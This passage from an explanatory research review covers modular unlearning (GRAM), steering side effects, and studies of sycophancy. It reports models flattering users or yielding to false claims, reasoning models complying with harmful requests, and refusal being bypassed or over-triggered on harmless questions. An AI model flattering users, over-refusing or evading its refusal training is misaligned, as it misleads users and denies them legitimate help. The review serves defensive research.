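A ratio of 0.6 on virology means that the model predicts virology text as well as an ordinary model did 60% of the way through training. In the first experiment, a model with 26 million parameters learned children's stories on 48 topics, four of which had their own modules. Roland and colleagues compared it with separate models trained on filtered data:

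| Stories | GRAM | Data filtering |
|---|---|---|
| General topics | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Topics with the module on | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| A removed topic (deadlines and time limits) | 0.61 | 0.65 |

The filtered model never saw a story from the deadlines category, but it still predicted such stories fairly well, scoring 0.65, because they are mostly ordinary English. An ablation that drove performance on a topic much lower would have to be damaging something more general than knowledge of that topic.

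The main experiment used a model with 800 million parameters and four modules: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics, and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Each topic supplied about 40 million tokens, compared with 16 billion tokens of general text. Because each module can be on or off, one training run produces 16 configurations. The researchers tested five of these in detail against five separately filtered models. GRAM closely matched filtering on both the topics it kept and those it removed, and it was roughly as resistant to relearning from a sample of about half a million tokens. When half of the training data was unlabelled, the compute ratio on removed topics was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for filtering.

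Low-rank adapters (LoRA), which are small sets of extra weights added to a finished model, also matched filtering when the labels were complete. Roland and colleagues trained one adapter for each topic, and adding or removing a single adapter worked about as well as switching a single GRAM module. When they turned on all four modules or all four adapters together, GRAM's virology performance stayed the same, while the LoRA model became worse in every category. Single ablations had made the two systems look equally modular, although only the GRAM modules could be combined without interfering with each other.

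Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison with filtering at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. GRAM's results stayed close to filtering's at every size, except for unusually good performance on the retained topic at 5 billion, which they attribute to their training settings. Larger models without the virology module fell further behind ordinary models of the same size on virology, but they add that larger models are still better at the removed topics in absolute terms.

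The AI company Anthropic collaborated on the research, but GRAM is not used in any of its production models, and Anthropic writes in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* that "we're not sure it ever will be." The experiments measured text prediction, not performance on practical tasks. Some dangerous abilities may also be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

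### Experts for language, logic and social reasoning

GRAM's modules store knowledge of particular subjects. In *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025) tried to build modules for the broad abilities that Han and colleagues looked for in ordinary models. They made four copies of every layer in a small pretrained language model and called the copies the language, logic, social and world experts. At each layer, a router sends each token to one expert.

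The researchers first trained the experts on 3,055 worked answers, in which another language model had assigned each sentence to one of the four experts. They then trained the router to make similar assignments, and finally trained the whole model on 939,000 ordinary examples without such labels. Nothing in the last stage forced the experts to keep their roles, so the model's organisation is less certain than GRAM's. However, the router still sent most tokens in mathematics problems to the logic expert and most tokens in texts about empathy to the social expert.

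Removing the logic expert sharply reduced scores on two mathematics tests, while removing the social expert slightly improved them. The effects on broader tests were less clear-cut. For example, removing the world expert also substantially lowered scores on some social tasks. *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* (2026), the later conference version, reports the same main pattern in Llama-based models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters.

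Removing the language expert reduced performance on every test, usually to chance level. The first few layers send most tokens to this expert whatever the task, so the later experts depend on its output. Removing a module that prepares the input for all the others will look like general damage. The language and logic experts therefore show only a single dissociation on these tests, even though the designers built them as separate modules.

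AlKhamissi and colleagues then checked whether localisers from brain research could find the experts. The language localiser mostly selected units in the language expert, and the localiser based on hard and easy sums mostly selected units in the logic expert. The social localiser failed to pick out the social expert, perhaps because it uses so few stories. Since it can miss a social module that researchers built, its failure in most of the ordinary models in *The LLM Language Network* doesn't show that those models lack one.

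### Searching for a known location

Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, tested whether methods for removing knowledge change the weights that store it. They chose the location of the knowledge before training, because finding it afterwards with an attribution method would only show whether two methods agree. They taught models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters the personal details of invented people, who were divided into groups. Training on each group's details could update only that group's own randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights.

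They then used three existing methods to remove some of these people's details. To score a method, they calculated the probability that it had changed a randomly chosen storage weight more, or in a more relevant way, than a randomly chosen weight elsewhere. Guessing would score 0.5. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method, SimNPO, scored 0.515. A simple method that used the researchers' knowledge of where the details were stored scored 0.915.

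SimNPO was nearly as good at forgetting as the method that was given the location, judging only by the model's answers. It produced this selective deficit while changing weights almost indiscriminately. Boglioni and colleagues then trained the models on other people's details and asked for the removed ones up to 200 times. The models gave fewer of the removed email addresses when the method had been given the location, but the two methods did equally well on phone numbers and driver's licences.

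These methods adjust weights rather than ablating parts, and the storage weights were scattered at random, which probably made them harder to detect than a natural group of neurons would be. Even so, the experiment shows that an intervention can remove one kind of answer and spare others without acting mainly on the weights that store the knowledge.

### How a true module behaves under ablation

The main difference between a designated module and the parts researchers have found in ordinary models is how much ability the model loses without them. Deleting a GRAM module removes nearly everything the model learned from that topic's training data. When Han and colleagues used mean replacement on such parts, their model kept most of its ability in every domain, so each ability must depend largely on other parts or have a backup.

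Collateral damage is small in both cases, so it does not distinguish a whole module from a small piece of one. The change in damage as the intervention grows is more informative. Roland and colleagues gradually increased a GRAM module's output from zero to its normal strength. Performance on the module's topic rose to that of an ordinary model, while general performance stayed the same. In the ordinary model, by contrast, stronger ablations did more harm to other domains.

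There is less evidence on relearning in ordinary models, because the main cross-task studies did not test it. Cloud and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Lo and others that language models can relearn a concept very quickly after researchers prune the neurons associated with it. They suggest this happens because it is hard to identify exactly the right parts after training. If so, pruning removes only some of the parts a model uses for a concept, and the model can relearn the concept using those that remain.

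An ordinary model could still contain modules that don't behave like GRAM's, because GRAM and SGTM train the rest of the network to work without the designated parts and ordinary training does not. A simple ablation test would have missed the virology neurons, which initially seemed to matter for all text, and the language expert, whose removal ruined performance on every task, even though both were deliberately designed as modules.

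Researchers could also use GRAM models to test the methods used on ordinary models. They could rank all the neurons in a GRAM model by attribution patching on virology questions, without using the labels, and count how many of the top 0.1% belong to the virology module. A high share would support using such rankings to find modules in ordinary models. If most of the top neurons were in the general part of the network, the ranking would have identified neurons that influence the answer but missed the module that holds the knowledge.

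## What targeted safety interventions would need

GRAM's designers decided before training what each module would hold. A developer with a finished model usually starts from an unwanted behaviour and has to find out what produces it. One such behaviour is sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them when they are wrong. A targeted intervention would remove sycophancy and leave everything else unchanged, including the model's willingness to agree with users who are right.

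Many recent attempts use activation steering, which adds a fixed direction to a layer's activity while the model generates text. Researchers usually find the direction by subtracting the average activity in examples without the behaviour from the average in examples with it. Adding the direction should strengthen the behaviour, and subtracting it should weaken it. Ablation removes activity instead of shifting it, but the requirements for a targeted intervention are the same.

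### Four requirements

A targeted intervention has to leave performance on untested tasks unchanged, because users will ask for things the developer did not anticipate. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured how often steering changes behaviours other than the intended one. They steered three models towards about 50 behaviours each, such as thoroughness or taking the initiative, and had another language model score the replies for 67 behaviours. Each steered behaviour had 22 to 33 side effects on average, or about a third to a half of the behaviours scored. The median effect was 0.20 to 0.25 on a four-point scale, while steering in random directions changed scores by only about 0.007.

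If an intervention changes 22 of 66 other behaviours, a researcher who checks one of them at random has a two-in-three chance of finding no side effect. Checking five at random would still miss every side effect about 12% of the time. A double dissociation includes only one such check for each intervention.

Tests of general ability are a poor substitute for wider checks. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026), steering three models against hallucination, the tendency to make things up, hardly changed their scores on a broad knowledge test. But the success rate of harmful requests fell by 39 to 85 percentage points, a welcome side effect that the test did not detect. *SteeringSafety* (2025) similarly reports that steering barely affected reasoning but often changed social behaviours such as sycophancy.

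The intervention also has to cover every route to the behaviour. The networks that learned two separate adders kept one when researchers removed the other. A language model may likewise have one route to flattery in casual conversation and another when the user claims to be an expert. Some behaviours may have no dedicated mechanism. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) imagines a system that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time, the system trades and denies it, which looks like deception, but it has no deception mechanism to remove.

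Self-repair can undo an intervention within a single run. The measured loss already includes the effect of self-repair on the test prompts, but the amount of self-repair varies between prompts, so the behaviour may return on others.

Finally, the effect has to survive further training, since developers and users often adapt a model after its release. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, edited the weights of five models to make their replies shorter, then trained the models further on ordinary data. They measured how much of the effect remained:

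preservation = (original length − length after training) / (original length − length after the edit)

In one model, the edit cut the average reply from 30.8 tokens to 17.1, and further training brought it back to 26.8. Only 4.0 tokens of the original 13.7-token reduction were therefore preserved, a fraction of 0.29. In three of the other models, the effect remained in full.

Glass and colleagues also edited models to suppress a behaviour learned in earlier training. After further training, the edit lost an average of 69% of its effect, even though only about 0.1% of the new examples favoured that behaviour. Across all the experiments, training reversed an average of 0.4% of the edit itself, so the models apparently regained the behaviour in some other way. In a separate experiment with different data and reinforcement learning, the edit lost only 2% of its effect. A developer can't tell how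 durable an edit is without knowing what training will follow.

| Requirement | What a double dissociation shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Selectivity on untested tasks | Each intervention largely spares one other task | Effects on all other tasks |
| Coverage of every route | The part matters for the test items | Routes that other inputs use |
| No self-repair | A loss remains after any self-repair on the test items | Self-repair on other inputs |
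| Stability under further training | Nothing | Whether the behaviour returns |

### When separability is enough

Separability may be all a developer needs if the model will not change, its uses are narrow enough to test, and an occasional failure does little harm. For example, a developer who wants a mathematics tutor to flatter its pupils less can steer the model even if it has no flattery module, then check its teaching on a large sample of real lessons and keep the change if nothing important gets worse.

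An intervention on a general-purpose assistant also needs the targeted part to be specialised, because the developer can test only a small fraction of what people will ask. If the part contributes mainly to one behaviour across a wide range of new tasks, that is some reason to expect the same on tasks the developer has not tested.

Functional modularity matters when a developer wants to combine interventions. Ten on/off switches have 1,024 possible settings, too many to test one by one. If the parts interact only in limited ways, the developer can predict most combinations from the effect of each switch alone. Roland and colleagues could combine GRAM modules in this way, but not LoRA adapters.

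Intervening on a real module does not guarantee that the capability is gone, since the model may have a second copy of the module. If a single failure would be serious, as with knowledge of how to make a weapon, the developer also needs evidence that nothing else in the model can perform the same function. How quickly the model relearns the capability after the intervention is better evidence of this than a double dissociation.

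### Two kinds of sycophancy

In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) adopt double dissociation as their standard for judging whether a model represents two kinds of sycophancy separately. In factual sycophancy, the model corrects a false claim, then accepts it when the user objects. In opinion sycophancy, the model first takes a neutral position, then endorses the user's opinion.

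The researchers wrote 3,000 conversations for each kind of sycophancy, in which the user pushes back with a phrase such as "That's plain wrong", and had Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B write the next reply. Another language model labelled each reply as sycophantic or not. For each kind and each model, they kept 500 sycophantic and 500 non-sycophantic conversations of similar average length.

They then trained linear probes to recognise one kind of sycophancy and tested them on the other. A linear probe is a simple classifier based on a direction in the model's activity. The scores below are AUCs, which give the probability that the probe ranks a random sycophantic reply above a random non-sycophantic one, so guessing gives 0.5.

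| Model | Probe trained on | Same kind | Other kind | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | Factual | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.07 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Opinion | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Factual | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Opinion | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.22 |

The probes transferred well in Gemma and poorly in Llama. Baez and colleagues conclude that Gemma has a largely unified representation of sycophancy, while Llama has two representations that are more distinct from each other.

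Wording may account for some of this transfer. A classifier given only the text of Gemma's replies scored 0.97 on factual sycophancy and 0.91 on opinion sycophancy, almost as high as the probes. Gemma often uses similar phrases when it gives in, such as "You are absolutely right to challenge me!" and "You're right to push back", and a probe that detected such phrases would transfer well. Testing the text-only classifier on the kind of sycophancy it wasn't trained on would show how much of the transfer is possible from text alone. "Unified" is also a matter of degree, because another probe could tell Gemma's factual sycophancy from its opinion sycophancy almost perfectly.

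Steering is a more direct test, because it changes what the model does. The next table gives the largest change in the rate of each kind of sycophancy, in percentage points, across the steering strengths that the researchers used:

| Model and behaviour | Factual direction | Opinion direction |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, factual sycophancy | 68 | 64 |
| Gemma, opinion sycophancy | 82 | 80 |
| Llama, factual sycophancy | 22 | 11 |
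| Llama, opinion sycophancy | 19 | 59 |

In Gemma, the two directions are interchangeable. In Llama, the results show a crossover, with each behaviour responding more to its own direction. But Baez and colleagues describe their standard as intervening on one behaviour while leaving the other intact, and the Llama results don't meet it. The factual direction changed opinion sycophancy by 19 points, almost as much as it changed factual sycophancy. A system in which both behaviours use the same two parts, but to different degrees, could produce these results.

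The cosine similarity between the two steering directions was +0.84 in Gemma and −0.11, close to a right angle, in Llama. These figures fit the other results but are weak evidence on their own, because Ong and colleagues found that the similarity of two directions explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. Similarity is symmetric, so it can't explain why, in one model, steering towards thoroughness made replies admit more uncertainty, while steering towards admitting uncertainty made them less thorough. Llama's two sycophancy directions each affected both behaviours, even though they are nearly at right angles.

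Baez and colleagues also tested whether the distinction is useful in practice. They steered Llama either with one direction from both kinds of example or with the two separate directions, each at its own strength. These are the lowest rates they reached without making too many replies unclassifiable:

| Steering | Factual sycophancy | Opinion sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| One combined direction | 11% | 14% |
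| Two separate directions | 9% | 7% |

The drop from 14% to 7% would be useful. However, two adjustable strengths give many more settings to try than one, so the lowest rate would tend to fall somewhat even if the distinction between facts and opinions were irrelevant. A fairer comparison would randomly split the mixed examples into two halves, make a direction from each, and search the same number of settings. The 9% and 7% may also come from different settings, but a developer would have to choose one setting for all conversations.

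This study tested whether probes and steering directions transfer, but it included no ablation, so it doesn't show whether either kind of sycophancy would remain if whatever produces the other were removed. It also measured no behaviour besides sycophancy, so it doesn't show whether steering would affect other tasks.

The opposite results in the two models cast doubt on universality, the assumption that allowed neuropsychologists to combine evidence from different patients. The models also behaved differently to begin with. Gemma gave in on 74% of the factual conversations and 26% of the opinion ones, compared with 34% and 44% for Llama. Each model also wrote its own replies, so the probes were trained on different text. Whatever the explanation, a developer could not assume that an intervention designed for one model would be equally selective in another.

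### Agreeing with truths and with falsehoods

A model that stopped agreeing with anyone would score perfectly on many tests of sycophancy. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) therefore tested both sides of each topic. For example, a user says that cats are better than dogs in one conversation and that dogs are better than cats in another. A model that agrees both times is probably deferring to the user. For topics with a right answer, such as the shape of the Earth, the method also shows whether steering makes the model reject true claims.

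Buchan steered Llama-3-8B along the direction from agreement to disagreement. Agreement with sycophantic items started at 93% and fell by 89%. Agreement with correct factual statements started at 96% and fell by 14%. A test that used only false statements would have missed the drop in agreement with correct ones, since the model rarely agreed with false statements even before steering.

This is a single dissociation, like the one between Lashley's simple and complex mazes. A general push towards disagreement would produce the same result if the model's agreement with facts were harder to shift. The model's activity for the two kinds of agreement occupied different subspaces, but the steering direction overlapped with both about equally. Buchan concludes that a distinction can be readable in a model's activity without being "writable" by a simple intervention.

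The damage to truthful agreement also depended on the prompt. The main test asked the model to answer as a friend in a casual conversation. In a later test with weaker steering, agreement with correct facts fell by 3% under that prompt. Under a neutral prompt, it fell from 100% to 70%, even though there was hardly any sycophancy to remove.

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) reached a more optimistic conclusion in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*. They steered three models with separate directions for sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise. In the largest model, Qwen3-30B, the direction for sycophantic agreement changed that behaviour by 16.6 percentage points, averaged across layers, and changed no other measured behaviour by more than 1.0. The direction for genuine agreement changed its target by 8.7 points and no other measured behaviour by more than 0.4.

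The starting rates could have produced the apparent double dissociation between sycophantic and genuine agreement. The unsteered models almost never agreed with false claims and nearly always agreed with true ones, so the researchers steered sycophantic agreement up and genuine agreement down. If a model had only one threshold for agreeing, lowering it would mainly increase agreement with false claims, because agreement with true ones could hardly rise. Raising it would mainly reduce agreement with true claims, because agreement with false ones could hardly fall. The model would then show opposite deficits that came from one quantity, like the listeners with different thresholds for reporting a tone.

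Other results are evidence against a single threshold for sycophantic and genuine agreement. The directions for the two were almost identical in early layers, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99, but nearly at right angles by layer 25. On a harder set of questions, where the model often agreed with false claims before steering, steering along the sycophantic agreement direction still changed that behaviour 4.5 times as much as the next most affected behaviour. For genuine agreement, the ratio was 2.9. The evidence that praise is separate is stronger still, because praise and agreement have no obvious shared threshold.

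Buchan may have found less selectivity because of where the steering was applied and how the steering direction was made. Buchan steered at layer 8, and Vennemeyer and colleagues found that early layers mainly distinguish agreement from disagreement. Buchan also made the direction by comparing all agreement with all disagreement, so there was little reason to expect it to isolate sycophantic agreement. Applying the dual-stance test to Vennemeyer and colleagues' directions, on topics where both kinds of agreement can increase or decrease, would resolve much of the conflict between the two studies.

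### Separate representations, shared machinery

Even when behaviors can be distinguished perfectly in a model's activity, a developer may have nothing to remove. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, studied three possible modes of sycophancy in Gemma-2-9B: agreeing out of warmth, flattering to win approval, and giving in to avoid conflict. They put the model in 948 situations with social pressure to agree and instructed it to adopt a different personality for each mode.

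From layer 14 onwards, linear probes identified the mode every time, while a language model that saw only the replies classified 57.8% of them correctly. The probes might have detected only the different instructions. But when the researchers removed the personalities and relied on the situations to produce each mode, the probes still reached 96.7% accuracy at layer 18. Differences in the wording of the situations could explain some of that accuracy.

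The circuits were much less distinct than the representations. Of the 96 attention heads that Jain and colleagues examined, 26 mattered more for the warm mode than for the other two. None mattered selectively for flattery or for avoiding conflict, and all three modes relied on mostly the same heads. Jain and colleagues conclude that separate representations do not imply separate circuits.

They also tested whether the directions that distinguish each mode are sufficient and whether they are necessary. Adding eight such directions to the activity of a neutral model reproduced 98% of the shift towards flattery, 86% of the shift towards warmth and 40% of the shift towards avoiding conflict. To measure necessity, they removed the directions while the model was in the relevant mode:

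necessity = (*D*_mode − *D*_random) / (*D*_layer − *D*_random)

*D* is the change in the model's next-word predictions after removing the mode's directions, the same number of random directions, or the whole layer's activity. The highest value of *D* was 0.063.

These values are low partly because the comparison is with zeroing a whole layer, which disrupts far more than sycophancy. Still, although a developer could use these directions to make the model flatter people, removing them would leave most of the behaviour in place. A probe or a successful steering experiment can't rule out such incomplete coverage, so the developer has to remove the direction and see whether the behaviour stops.

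### Does reasoning mask a safety mechanism?

Models trained to reason at length before answering often comply with more harmful requests than ordinary models do. In *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms*, Li, Si and colleagues (2026) tested whether this training had erased the models' earlier safety behaviour by pruning neurons that seemed to matter for reasoning. They selected the top 40% of neurons on reasoning problems and excluded any in the top 30% on safety examples.

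Li and colleagues found that targeted pruning made harmful answers much rarer in both models they tested, while pruning a random 20% of neurons made no difference. They conclude that the safety mechanism survives the training but an overactive reasoning mechanism masks it. The first half of this conclusion is plausible if the pruned models were really refusing, because pruning is unlikely to teach a model what to refuse.

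The experiment is weaker evidence for two mechanisms. Li and colleagues ablated in only one direction and didn't report how well the pruned models could reason. If those models had become worse at answering any difficult question, some of their answers might have been harmless only because they were useless. The selection rule protected neurons that were important for safety, and they chose the pruning thresholds using the models' scores on one of the safety tests. The random control didn't repeat that search. It may also have pruned a different number of neurons, since the selection rule could pick anywhere from 10% to 40% of them.

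Pruning also improved a behaviour, so the usual proof about crossovers, which assumes that damage never helps, does not apply. A single quantity could be responsible, such as a tendency to work through whatever the user asks. Reducing it would harm reasoning and increase refusals. Li and colleagues provide data that help to test this idea, because they also tried safety prompts and a training method called SafeReAct. This method makes the model's activity on harmful requests more like the pruned model's, while preserving its activity on reasoning problems. These are some of their results for the model with 8 billion parameters:

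| Version | Harmful answers | Mathematics problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 33% | 88% |
| With a safety prompt | 17% | 77% |
| After SafeReAct | 0% | 87% |

Adding the prompt made the model safer but worse at mathematics. The SafeReAct version was both safer and better at mathematics than the prompted one. Dunn and Kirsner call this pattern, in which two measures move in opposite directions in one comparison and together in another, a reversed association. It counts against a simple trade-off between safety and reasoning.

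The SafeReAct result doesn't establish separate mechanisms for safety and reasoning, since the two abilities might share the same processes, and SafeReAct may have taught the model something new. A better test would report safety and reasoning after every ablation, including one aimed at neurons that matter for safety. It would also count clear refusals separately from useless answers.

### Should safety behaviour be separable?

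Targeted interventions on safety behaviour have conflicting aims, because if a developer can cleanly separate a behaviour from the rest of the network, somebody else can cleanly remove it.

Some researchers therefore try to make refusal less separable. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, train models to refuse harmful requests through several independent routes, so that if one fails, the others still work. In five models, attempts to get around refusal succeeded 1.6% of the time on average, compared with 11% to 48% in the original models. Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronGuard*, spread safety signals across more neurons during training and also report that such attempts succeed at rates near zero.

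Earlier work suggests that protecting one location is not enough. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) cites several studies in which models became less safe during further training, even though researchers had found weights that mattered for safety and kept them fixed.

Redundancy has drawbacks. Coalson and Hong tested whether their models would answer harmless questions that resemble harmful ones. The share answered fell from 72% to 46% in Llama2-7B and from 100% to 76% in Gemma2-9B, but hardly changed in Qwen2.5-14B. Gao and colleagues found that improving safety and learning the user's task often required opposite changes to the weights, so they had to add a step to resolve the conflict.

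The redundant models are also harder to edit. A developer who wants to correct excessive refusal has to adjust every route, and changing just one may have no visible effect. Coalson and Hong disabled all ten refusal directions they had identified in one of their models, and the success rate of harmful requests rose only from 0% to 1%. Ablating any one route would also leave refusal intact, so a researcher looking for a double dissociation, the test this kind of research relies on, might conclude that none of the routes contributes to refusal.

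Developers can avoid part of the conflict by treating dangerous knowledge and safety behaviour differently. GRAM and Selective Gradient Masking gather dangerous knowledge in one place so that developers can delete it before releasing a model. Someone who later tampers with the model then gains nothing by finding the empty module. Refusal has to keep working after release, so developers have more reason to spread it across the network, even though that makes it harder to correct.
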